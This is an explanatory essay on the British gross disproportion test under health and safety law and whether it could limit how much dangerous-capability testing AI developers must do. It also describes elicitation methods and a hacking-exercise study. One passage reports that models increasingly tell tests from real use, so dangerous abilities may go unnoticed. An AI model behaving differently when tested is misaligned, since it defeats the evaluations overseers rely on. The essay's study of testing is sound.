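# "So far as is reasonably practicable" and the gross disproportion test as a limit on AI capability testing

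## What does "reasonably practicable" mean, and why ask it of AI testing?

British health and safety law uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) to limit how much employers and others must do to protect people from harm. The phrase appears throughout the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain, and in many related regulations. Someone under such a duty must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

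AI developers have a similar problem. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and a tester who tries harder often finds more, so the right amount of testing isn't obvious. If a law obliged developers to test, a court or regulator would eventually have to decide how much was enough, and the 1974 wording is one standard they could use.

### The duty and who carries it

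Section 2(1) of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3(1) extends the duty to people the business doesn't employ but whose health or safety it might put at risk, such as a pedestrian walking under scaffolding or a family living beside a chemical works. Other sections place duties on people who control premises and on companies that design, make, import or supply equipment and substances for use at work. Anyone with one of these duties is usually called a duty holder.

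The Act sets a goal. Under a goal-setting duty, a firm must keep people from falling so far as is reasonably practicable, and it may do that with a rail or a net, or by moving the job to ground level. A fixed rule would specify the means, such as a guard rail of a given height on every platform, and an inspector could check it with a tape measure. The main regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In *ALARP "at a glance"* (updated 2024), a guide for its newer staff, HSE calls this flexibility a great advantage because duty holders can choose the method that suits them and try new ones. It also admits that both the firm and the inspector have to use judgement, which is a drawback. They can mostly rely on established good practice, but a new technology may have none, and then somebody has to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly.

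The title of HSE's guide uses the engineers' term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which describes the level to which HSE expects duty holders to reduce a risk. HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as interchangeable, except that anyone drafting a formal legal document must use the statutory words. Grammatically, though, SFAIRP qualifies what a person must do, while ALARP describes how low a risk must end up. That difference may matter for AI testing, because testing a model is something a person does, but it does not by itself lower any risk.

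### Weighing a risk against a sacrifice

Safety specialists distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and HSE's first example is water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how severe the harm would be. Wet stairs in a locked, empty building are still a hazard, but the risk is close to zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies nearly the same definitions to AI. By those definitions, a model that can write working attack software is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on who can access the model, what they would do with the software, and what safeguards are in place.

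The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. As HSE explains it to its staff, the presumption is that the duty holder will adopt a safety measure unless they can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it stops five members of staff from bruising their knees, but obviously proportionate if it prevents a major explosion that could kill 150 people.

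Both cases are easy partly because HSE leaves out the likelihoods. Spending £1 million to save 150 lives works out at under £7,000 per life, which nobody would call excessive. But if the explosion had only a one-in-a-million chance of ever happening, the same money would avert 0.00015 expected deaths, at more than £6 billion per life, and the answer would no longer be obvious. HSE accepts that remote chances of one-off events require judgement rather than a simple formula. Many of the dangers that worry AI developers resemble the explosion, except that nobody has a reliable figure for their likelihood.

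Reducing a risk to ALARP does not mean eliminating it. HSE tells its staff plainly that harm will sometimes occur even where the duty holder has done everything the law requires. According to Feakins and colleagues, the duty holder is responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

In some hazardous industries the duty holder must also set out the reasoning in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case states the objectives the system must meet, presents evidence that it meets them, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until someone makes a convincing case otherwise, which favours caution much as the legal test does. Britain's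 nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against a list of rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### What a model can do depends on how hard someone tries

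Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can. A model's answer to a plain question is a poor guide to its limits. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. They also build scaffolds, which are software that lets the model act, see the result and try again. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have.

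A small experiment shows the effect. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, 85 hacking exercises of high-school level, each of which required it to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system. With a basic set-up, one attempt and at most ten actions per exercise, GPT-4o solved 26. With ten attempts per exercise, it solved 43. The researchers then read the logs and found mundane obstacles. Often the model had found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. They installed the tools it kept trying to use, showed it the full history of its own actions, allowed it more turns, and prompted it to write out a thought before each step. With these changes and five attempts per exercise, it solved 78. Adding a planning step from a stronger model, o1-preview, raised the total to 81.

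A tester who had stopped at 26 would have reported that GPT-4o was weak at hacking. Turtayev and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the exercises in training, because their agent got nine right when told to submit flags without solving anything. But nine is far less than the 52-point gap between the scores of 26 and 78, and GPT-4o could draw on any answers it had memorised in both set-ups.

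The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in testing and what it could do with more skilled or costly effort. For the first GPT-4o score, the gap was at least 52 exercises out of 85. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method made much more difference on certain tasks than the model version did.

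The gap matters because developers base decisions on test results. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how the company will manage risk as its models grow more capable. Thresholds are a central part of these frameworks, in which companies commit to specific actions if a model reaches them. With weak elicitation, tests may never show that a model has reached a threshold, even if it has. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a budget of 2 million tokens, the fragments of text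 that models read and write. The same model might reach 30% on 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

### Why a duty to test would need a stopping point

A tester can nearly always do more, such as try another prompt, test for another week or use ten times the computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) explains that if a model's score is still climbing when the evaluation ends, the reported figure is only a lower bound. This is common in hacking tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on one set of hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at a cap of 50 million tokens. But on a set of medical questions, all six models they tested levelled off within the usual budget. Extra testing therefore does not always reveal more, but testers have to do some to find out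 whether it will.

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 a run on average, and always less than $60. But a serious evaluation needs many tasks, each repeated several times, and on AISI's figures each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so equal gains cost more and more. Computing is probably not the most expensive part, either. Elicitation takes skilled people who could otherwise be building safeguards, and a developer that waits for the results may have to hold back a release. The old formula of money, time or trouble covers these burdens quite well.

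A duty to test as much as possible would have no end, while a fixed list of required tests would become outdated as elicitation methods improved. Gross disproportion might set a limit between the two, but that depends on whether the duty covers testing at all, how to measure what a test is worth, and what a clean result proves.

The main duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* are about making people safe, but testing a model doesn't lower the risk unless the developer acts on the results. However, section 6 requires makers and suppliers of articles for use at work to carry out "such testing and examination as may be necessary" to meet their duty to make those articles safe. Parliament presumably had machinery in mind, and it is far from clear that a model people use over the internet is an "article" in this sense.

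The value of a test is hard to measure for a related reason. An engineer can estimate how many falls a guard rail will prevent, but a test prevents harm only when its result changes a decision. Its value therefore depends on how likely a bad result is and what the developer would do about one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Another round of testing may avert little harm if a company has already added the safeguards, but a great deal if it hopes to leave them off.

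A test that finds no dangerous ability is only as reassuring as the effort put into finding one. For human misuse, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats this as a comparison of labour and skill between the testers and the adversaries they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they do not outmatch the whole community of people who tinker with openly published models. The model may also behave differently under test. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

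Even so, Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rest on "inability", the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, with capability tests as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that no other safety-critical industry would rely so heavily on testing at the end. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash when tested.

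## Is gross disproportion still the legal test in Britain?

Gross disproportion is still the test in practice, although the phrase does not appear in the 1974 Act. It comes from one sentence in a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, under a statute that Parliament has since replaced. HSE still teaches the test to its inspectors. But a Supreme Court judge criticised a very similar phrase in 2011, and in 2025 a government-commissioned review proposed dropping the test. Ministers then promised a milder change, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has become law.

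### The fall in the roadway

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every "travelling road" secure. These are the underground passages that miners use to get to and from their work. A hidden defect caused the side of one such road, which had no artificial support, to fall in and kill a timberman, a worker who puts up supports. The claim over his death, against the public corporation that ran Britain's coal mines, the National Coal Board, went to the Court of Appeal.

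The legal advice charity CASCAIDr reproduces the headnote of the case, the law reporter's summary. The duty to keep the road secure was absolute, and the Board could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Safety textbooks usually say that the Board objected to the expense of shoring up every roadway in every mine, and that the court replied that the question was which roadways needed it. In the headnote, the reason is simply that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, even though more than half of the roads already had artificial support.

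The Board lost because it had not weighed the risk against the burden of averting it, and pointing to a large cost for the whole industry did not make up for that. An AI developer under a similar duty would have the same difficulty if it argued only that testing is expensive and never ends. It would have to say which further tests it had considered and why it had left them out.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", so a mine owner doesn't have to take every possible precaution. The owner must make a "computation" that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

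If a new support costs £30,000 and would avert harm that an economist values at £20,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Asquith put no figure on "gross", but under his test the owner would probably have to install the support, because £30,000 is not grossly more than £20,000.

Asquith added that the owner must make the computation before the accident. This protects the owner from hindsight, since a fall that has already killed someone will always look worth preventing. The rule also makes it harder for an owner to rely in court on a calculation that nobody made at the time.

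Read literally, Asquith's sentence means that a gross disproportion is enough to excuse the owner, not that it is necessary. The Board had made no calculation at all, so the court didn't need to decide whether a smaller disproportion would also have been enough. HSE and most safety engineers have nevertheless read the sentence as making gross disproportion the minimum.

### Later judges who left out "grossly"

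Five years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a very similar case and reached the opposite result. A mining company tapped its roofs to check them but did not prop them, according to the catchwords in ICLR's *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd*. A roof fell and killed an employee because of "slickenside", an unusual rock condition that no known method could detect before a fall. The claimant argued that the company could have propped every roof, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

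The Lords rejected this. The UK Supreme Court reviewed their reasons in 2011, and its summary shows that they relied little on Asquith's formula. Lord Reid thought that a firm must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". The relevant circumstances were that the danger was very rare, and that propping would have taken considerable though not prohibitive trouble and expense, would not have given anything like complete protection, and would have created a false sense of security. A clean result from a weak AI test could equally create a false sense of security.

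Lord Reid's formula in *Marshall* omits the word "grossly", as lawyers often point out. Lord Keith went further, doubting that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter on its own. He thought no general rule could safely measure whether an owner had done enough. On that view, a court decides what was reasonable by looking at everything relevant, including that proportion. Lord Reid still favoured safety to some extent, warning that a court should not lightly call a practicable precaution unreasonable when men's lives may be at stake. The Lords did not overrule *Edwards*, so later courts could draw on both cases.

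Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories, reported in 1990, applied the phrase to the 1974 Act itself. A flash fire had killed a contractor's employee who was cleaning a paint-spray booth at a car factory, after the contractor's staff ignored the agreed precautions. The House of Lords held that the car maker committed no offence, because it could not reasonably have foreseen this. The relevant factors were the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. Lord Goff said the likelihood of the danger must be weighed against the means of removing it, including the cost. Asquith had described a similar weighing, but Lord Goff's explanation did not depend on how far one side had to outweigh the other.

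The most direct challenge to the qualification was case C-127/05, in which the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice, arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" made the British duty too weak. A European directive of 1989 required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, with exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission objected that a British employer could escape liability by proving that a measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In 2007 the Court dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to show that the British wording fell short of the directive. The Court did not need to decide whether the disproportion had to be gross. Eighteen years later the test faced the opposite complaint, that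 it was too strict on employers.

### Who has to prove it

A prosecutor normally has to prove every part of a crime. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, however, a firm accused of failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The prosecutor must first show that the firm exposed people to a material risk. In a 2008 case, R v Chargot, Lord Hope said that the Act was not concerned with risks that are "trivial or fanciful" and did not aim at an environment entirely free of risk. The firm then has to prove its excuse on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

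Reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial is in tension with the presumption of innocence, but the Court of Appeal held in R v Davies in 2002 that section 40 was compatible with human rights law. The firm generally knows far better than the prosecutor what precautions it considered and what they would have cost. The House of Lords had taken a similar position in a civil case in the 1960s, Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons, where a majority held that an employer defending a claim under the Factories Act 1961 had to prove that a safer workplace was not reasonably practicable.

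The burden of proof and the word "gross" are separate advantages for the person seeking more safety. Without the word "gross", a firm would still have to bring the evidence on risks and costs, and would lose if that evidence was evenly balanced or missing. For AI testing, the burden of proof may matter more than the word "gross", because a developer that could not estimate what another month of elicitation would cost, or what it might reveal, would struggle to prove any disproportion.

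### The "unjustified gloss"

The best-known criticism of the test comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a group of test cases about hearing loss among knitting-factory workers from noise below the officially recommended limit. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, reported that the employers largely won, by three judges to two. Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville formed the majority.

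In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith wrote that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the case for a precaution. She based this on two decisions older than *Marshall*. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called her suggestion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (paragraph 84). In his view, an employer simply had to show that he had done all that was reasonably practicable.

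Lord Mance was therefore criticising the phrase "substantial disproportion", and the words "gross disproportion" do not appear in the paragraph. His criticism probably applies to "gross disproportion" too, because "gross" is stronger than "substantial", which he already thought added too much to the statute.

But the passage is *obiter*, a remark the decision didn't need, so later judges may follow it but don't have to. Lord Mance had already concluded that a workplace's safety is judged by the knowledge and standards of its time. He accepted that the court therefore did not strictly need to decide whether the Court of Appeal's approach to "reasonably practicable" was correct. Lord Dyson gave a separate judgment, but even full agreement from him and Lord Saville would not have made the passage binding. The case also concerned the Factories Act 1961 rather than the 1974 Act, though the two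 contain much the same qualification.

Paragraph 84 could still help a defendant. Lord Mance relied on *Marshall*, a House of Lords decision that outranks *Edwards*. He also thought that the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for negligence, the ordinary civil wrong of failing to take reasonable care. In both, a court considers how serious and imminent the danger is and whether the precautions are in proportion to it. If that is right, the statutory duty is close to the ordinary duty of care, except that the employer rather than the injured worker has the burden of proof on precautions, and it is less demanding than the presumption HSE teaches.

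HSE's 2024 guide still presents *Edwards* as the test, thirteen years after *Baker* cast doubt on it. That seems defensible, since the remark in *Baker* was non-binding and no court has overruled *Edwards*. But the gross disproportion test is less firmly established in law than regulators' confident use of it suggests.

### The proposal to drop the test

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended settling the matter with regulations under the 1974 Act that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate" (Recommendation 8). The review, published in November, was the final report of the Taskforce, which the government had set up under the economist John Fingleton to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and at lower cost.

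A court or regulator applying the new test would consider the nature of the hazard, how likely it was to occur, and how many people it might foreseeably harm and how badly. It would also consider the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, any relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place, wholly or in part. Asquith would have recognised most of these factors but not the last, because the *Edwards* test does not weigh the benefits of running the mine, except so far as losing them counts as part of the money, time or trouble.

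The Taskforce based its proposal partly on inconsistency in the case law. The test in one early authority was only whether precautions were disproportionate, others required gross disproportion, and Lord Mance had criticised the stricter version. The Taskforce slightly misreported his criticism by saying he had called the phrase "gross disproportion" an unjustified gloss, though it noted that lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, made the same mistake. The firm had contributed to the proposal, and Nail wrote that the recommended test was "substantively identical" to one in the firm's submission to the Taskforce.

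The Taskforce also argued that Britain was an outlier because other countries do not use gross disproportion. That is too sweeping, since Australia's model safety law uses "grossly disproportionate" in its definition of "reasonably practicable".

Its practical evidence came from reactor projects. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to the height at which the design stored spent fuel. They were applying a fuel-lifting limit taken from a fundamentally different reactor design. One alternative, a ramp, would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken a good deal of time and money. Elsewhere in the project, the designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

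These examples are good evidence that something had gone wrong, but weaker evidence for changing the legal test. The Taskforce itself described the alternatives for the fuel pool as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test already gave the right answer, although reaching it took too long. It seems the designers could have refused the filters under *Edwards* if they had been willing to argue. Much of the Taskforce's own explanation concerns behaviour. The Taskforce says that firms give in to inspectors because they expect an argument to cost more than compliance, and that they treat guidance as a set of rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, similarly acknowledges examples in which industry or regulators interpreted SFAIRP in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes, and sees room for better understanding within the present framework.

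A stronger argument for changing the test is that it leaves out the harm caused by delaying a project. On the Taskforce's figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in south-west England, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which also harms people's health when it is burned. If a safety measure delays the reactor, some of that harm continues, and it may exceed the harm the measure prevents. A test that favours the measure even when its costs exceed its benefits could then make people less safe overall. The Taskforce noted that regulators cannot consider such effects in individual decisions, and thought the government should consider them when it clarified the test.

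AI developers could make the same argument about a delayed release if, for example, the model would speed up medical research. That benefit would be harder to verify than a tonnage of carbon. The "desirable activity" factor would allow the argument, and a developer is likely to regard almost all its own releases as desirable.

### Objections

Measures like the £30,000 support are compulsory under *Edwards*, as HSE reads it, but might not be under a test of simple proportion. If no such measures exist in practice, changing the test would achieve nothing except perhaps clarity. If they do exist, firms could stop taking some of them, and the people they protect would face slightly more risk. That added risk might be worth accepting in exchange for cheaper and cleaner electricity.

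In 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), barristers accepted that the present system causes delay and uncertainty, but objected to treating caution as a form of inefficiency. Nuclear regulators have long judged proportionality within a precautionary framework, and if ministers redescribe that precaution as waste, proportionality will permit more risk than before. The barristers also expected legal challenges if regulators seemed to put speed ahead of their statutory duties, particularly under pressure from ministers. They were criticising the reforms as a whole, but their criticism applies with some force to recommendation 8, since one of its factors is policy guidance that a minister can write.

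Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex are more hostile. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they contend that the government's programme rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. Their complaint about trade-offs seems fair when applied to the legal test, for the arithmetical reason given above. Trade unions also have a stake, because their members work on nuclear sites and would bear part of any extra risk. The government promised to consult them before legislating.

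### What the government promised, and what has happened since

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. Its detailed reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (13 March 2026), was more cautious about the legal test. Ministers said that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and that they would define it to make things easier for employers in the nuclear industry. They planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes before the end of the year. They also promised to maintain the level of protection for workers and the public.

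This change is much smaller than the Taskforce wanted. Defining a term normally means keeping it, so nuclear firms would still face a gross disproportion test, though a clearer one. Recommendation 8 would have abolished the test, and not only for nuclear firms. Nail pointed out that the recommendation had important consequences for safety regulation well beyond the industry.

The annex to the same document makes this less clear. There the government undertook to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", having regard to the Taskforce's suggested changes, so a definition of proportionality could still replace gross disproportion. The annex also refers to section 15 of the 1974 Act, whereas the Taskforce had named section 50. The two references conflict less than they appear to, since section 15 contains the power to make safety regulations and section 50 deals with how ministers exercise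 it. Section 15 also lets ministers modify the Act's general duties for a particular class of case, which would suit a rule for nuclear employers alone.

It is unclear whether the promised consultation ever opened. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gave a fairly full account of progress in mid-September without mentioning one. By then both the Prime Minister and the Chancellor who had launched the programme had left those posts. ONR did run a public consultation from 27 July to 18 September, publicised in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026), but it covered the principles ONR inspectors use to assess safety cases. A regulator's guidance can change how inspectors apply the test, but it can't change the statute or overrule *Edwards*.

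Other parts of the programme were running late. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days overdue. The mention of risk definitions probably refers to a separate expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk, which was due to report in June. In late November, Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, still gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole overhaul. The earlier deadline for the legal definition, the end of 2026, now looks very hard to meet.

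Even if the definition is introduced, the version in the main text of the government's reply would apply only to nuclear employers. An AI developer that owed a duty under the 1974 Act would still be subject to the *Edwards* test, section 40 and a court's interpretation of Lord Mance's remark.

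## How do nuclear and offshore regulators work out gross disproportion?

No British court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and neither HSE nor ONR has a formula for it. Inspectors start from the size of the risk. If it is very high, they give little weight to cost, and if it is very low, they rarely ask for further precautions. For risks in between, they compare the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would avert, and the higher the risk, the more they expect a firm to spend for each life saved. Both regulators have published numbers to guide these judgements, although HSE has withdrawn the documents that explained them in most detail.

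### The tolerability of risk

The numbers regulators use began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE first published the resulting framework, known as the tolerability of risk, in 1988, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it beyond the nuclear industry in 2001.

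In ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, while confident that someone is controlling it properly. The framework calls the highest risks unacceptable and the lowest broadly acceptable. Risks between the two are not negligible, and are tolerable only if the duty holder has reduced them to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

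| Risk per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a person on or off a nuclear site from a radiation accident there (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation accidents that kill 100 people or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

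The upper limit for workers is generous. Someone who spent 40 years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of dying from it. HSE puts the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at less than 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because people who live near a plant have the risk imposed on them. Outside the nuclear industry, HSE also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

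### Where cost is no defence

Above the upper limit, a firm can't justify the risk by pointing to the cost of reducing it. In a draft of its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE (2004) ruled out any activity in the unacceptable region "irrespective of cost and without the test of gross disproportion", unless the firm could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons to continue. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on chemical plants, took nearly the same position. For example, if a plant exposed its workers to a 1 in 500 yearly risk of death, the owner would have to reduce the risk or stop, even if a safer process would cost fifty times the value of the lives saved.

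This is mostly policy rather than law. ONR says that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, and that the SFAIRP duty applies at every level of risk. Regulations do set some fixed limits, such as maximum radiation doses for workers. If a nuclear plant exceeds one of ONR's other upper limits, ONR's policy is that the level of gross disproportion should be "very high", and it will consider shutting the plant down.

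A store of old radioactive waste, however, remains dangerous whether or not anyone is running it. ONR may therefore let such a facility continue to exceed the limit if its owner has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a clear plan to reduce it later. An AI developer that had published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be in a similar position because it could not recall the copies.

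Policy also differs from the law for the lowest risks. HSE's chemical circular assumed that a firm with broadly acceptable risks needed to do nothing more once it followed good practice, though it should at least consider obvious, cheap improvements. ONR also generally stops seeking improvements at that level, but says it does so to make the best use of its staff. A firm that ignored a cheap, effective precaution could still be breaking the law, even if an inspector was unlikely to raise it.

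### HSE's procedure for major hazards

Most industrial risks fall between the two boundaries, where the firm has to make the comparison Asquith described. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE document, set out how inspectors should check that comparison. HID was the Hazardous Installations Directorate, the part of HSE that dealt with chemical plants and offshore platforms. HSE had marked the document as withdrawn by the end of January 2026, but it is still the clearest account of the arithmetic.

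The firm begins with relevant good practice, the standards that a regulator already accepts as satisfying the law. If those don't fully cover the hazard, the firm estimates the baseline risk, meaning how likely each foreseeable accident is with the present precautions and how many people it would kill. It then lists every further precaution it could take. HSE wanted firms to compare every option with the same baseline and to adopt every option, or combination of options, that was reasonably practicable. A firm could not choose a much cheaper but less protective option if the better one was also reasonably practicable.

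The sacrifice is the net cost of a measure to the firm. If a new fire-protection system costs £400,000 but saves the firm £150,000 in repairs and replacement equipment, the sacrifice is £250,000. The benefit is the deaths and injuries averted, plus savings such as lower costs for the emergency services, minus any new risk the measure creates for others. In HSE's example, a chemical plant replaces one large storage tank with drums. This makes the neighbours safer but creates a new danger for the workers who change the drums, and the firm has to subtract that new risk from the benefit.

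To compare a measure's costs with its safety benefits, HSE puts a money value on each expected death averted, the "value of preventing a fatality". This value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Dividing the measure's net cost by the money value of its benefits gives a ratio. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), the measure is not worth doing if that ratio exceeds the disproportion factor, the multiple by which costs may exceed benefits before the law stops requiring the measure.

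### How large is the factor?

The best-known figures come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, costs could be up to 3 times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors took these figures as a starting point.

HID used a sliding scale for the disproportion factor. The factor was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to being broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. For risks in between, it was a matter of professional judgement. Inspectors also had to remember that a ratio of 2 may not really differ from a ratio of 1, given the errors in the estimates.

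These figures have no legal force, and both regulators judge disproportion case by case. ONR now mentions only the factor of 10 for high risks, again as a starting point. A firm that rejected safety measures costing more than three times their benefit would have a respectable argument to put to an inspector, but couldn't be sure a court would agree.

HSE's chemical circular also acknowledged that nobody had settled how the factor should rise between the two boundaries. Suppose the factor is 1 at the lower boundary and 10 at the upper one, and a worker's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000. If the factor rises in proportion to the increase in risk, it will be about 1.9 for this worker. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk grows tenfold, it will be 7. Both methods fit the idea that larger risks justify larger sacrifices, but the second would require the firm to spend nearly four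 times as much as the first.

### An offshore example

Suppose 50 people work on an offshore platform, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a fire in any year. A new fire-protection system would halve that risk for the next 20 years, reducing each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 20,000. The 50 workers would accumulate 1,000 worker-years of exposure over that period, so the system would avert 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.05 expected deaths.

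At an assumed £2 million per death averted, the benefit is worth £100,000. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost more than that. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must install it at any net cost up to £300,000, and with a factor of 10, up to £1 million. The £250,000 system costs two and a half times its benefit, so it would be compulsory under either factor.

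The £2 million is a round number, and official values change with prices and incomes. HID's procedure used about £1 million, and the chemical circular gave £1.65 million for 2008. Consumer prices have risen by more than half since then, so the 2008 figure would be roughly £2.5 million today. The pipeline industry's guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), updated its value in January. The most the operator would have to spend changes in proportion to the value used.

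| Value per death averted | Benefit | Limit at a factor of 3 | Limit at a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1.65 million (HSE's 2008 figure) | £82,500 | £247,500 | £825,000 |
| £2 million (assumed) | £100,000 | £300,000 | £1 million |
| £2.5 million (2008 figure adjusted for inflation) | £125,000 | £375,000 | £1.25 million |

At the 2008 value and a factor of 3, the £250,000 system would cost £2,500 too much to be compulsory. Inspectors are not supposed to treat the numbers so precisely that a difference this small decides whether the system is required.

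A fuller calculation would also discount benefits that arrive later. HSE recommends an effective rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits, compared with 3.5% for costs, because people value safety more as they grow richer. At £2 million per death, discounting reduces the 20-year benefit from £100,000 to about £86,000, so the limit at a factor of 3 falls to about £258,000.

The risk estimate matters far more than any of this. HID warned that the estimated frequency of an accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The system is worth only £10,000 if the workers' real risk is 1 in 100,000, but £1 million, before any disproportion factor is applied, if it is 1 in 1,000. The higher risk would also put the workers at the edge of the unacceptable region. HSE therefore expects firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially if they are using the analysis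 to justify not adopting a safety measure.

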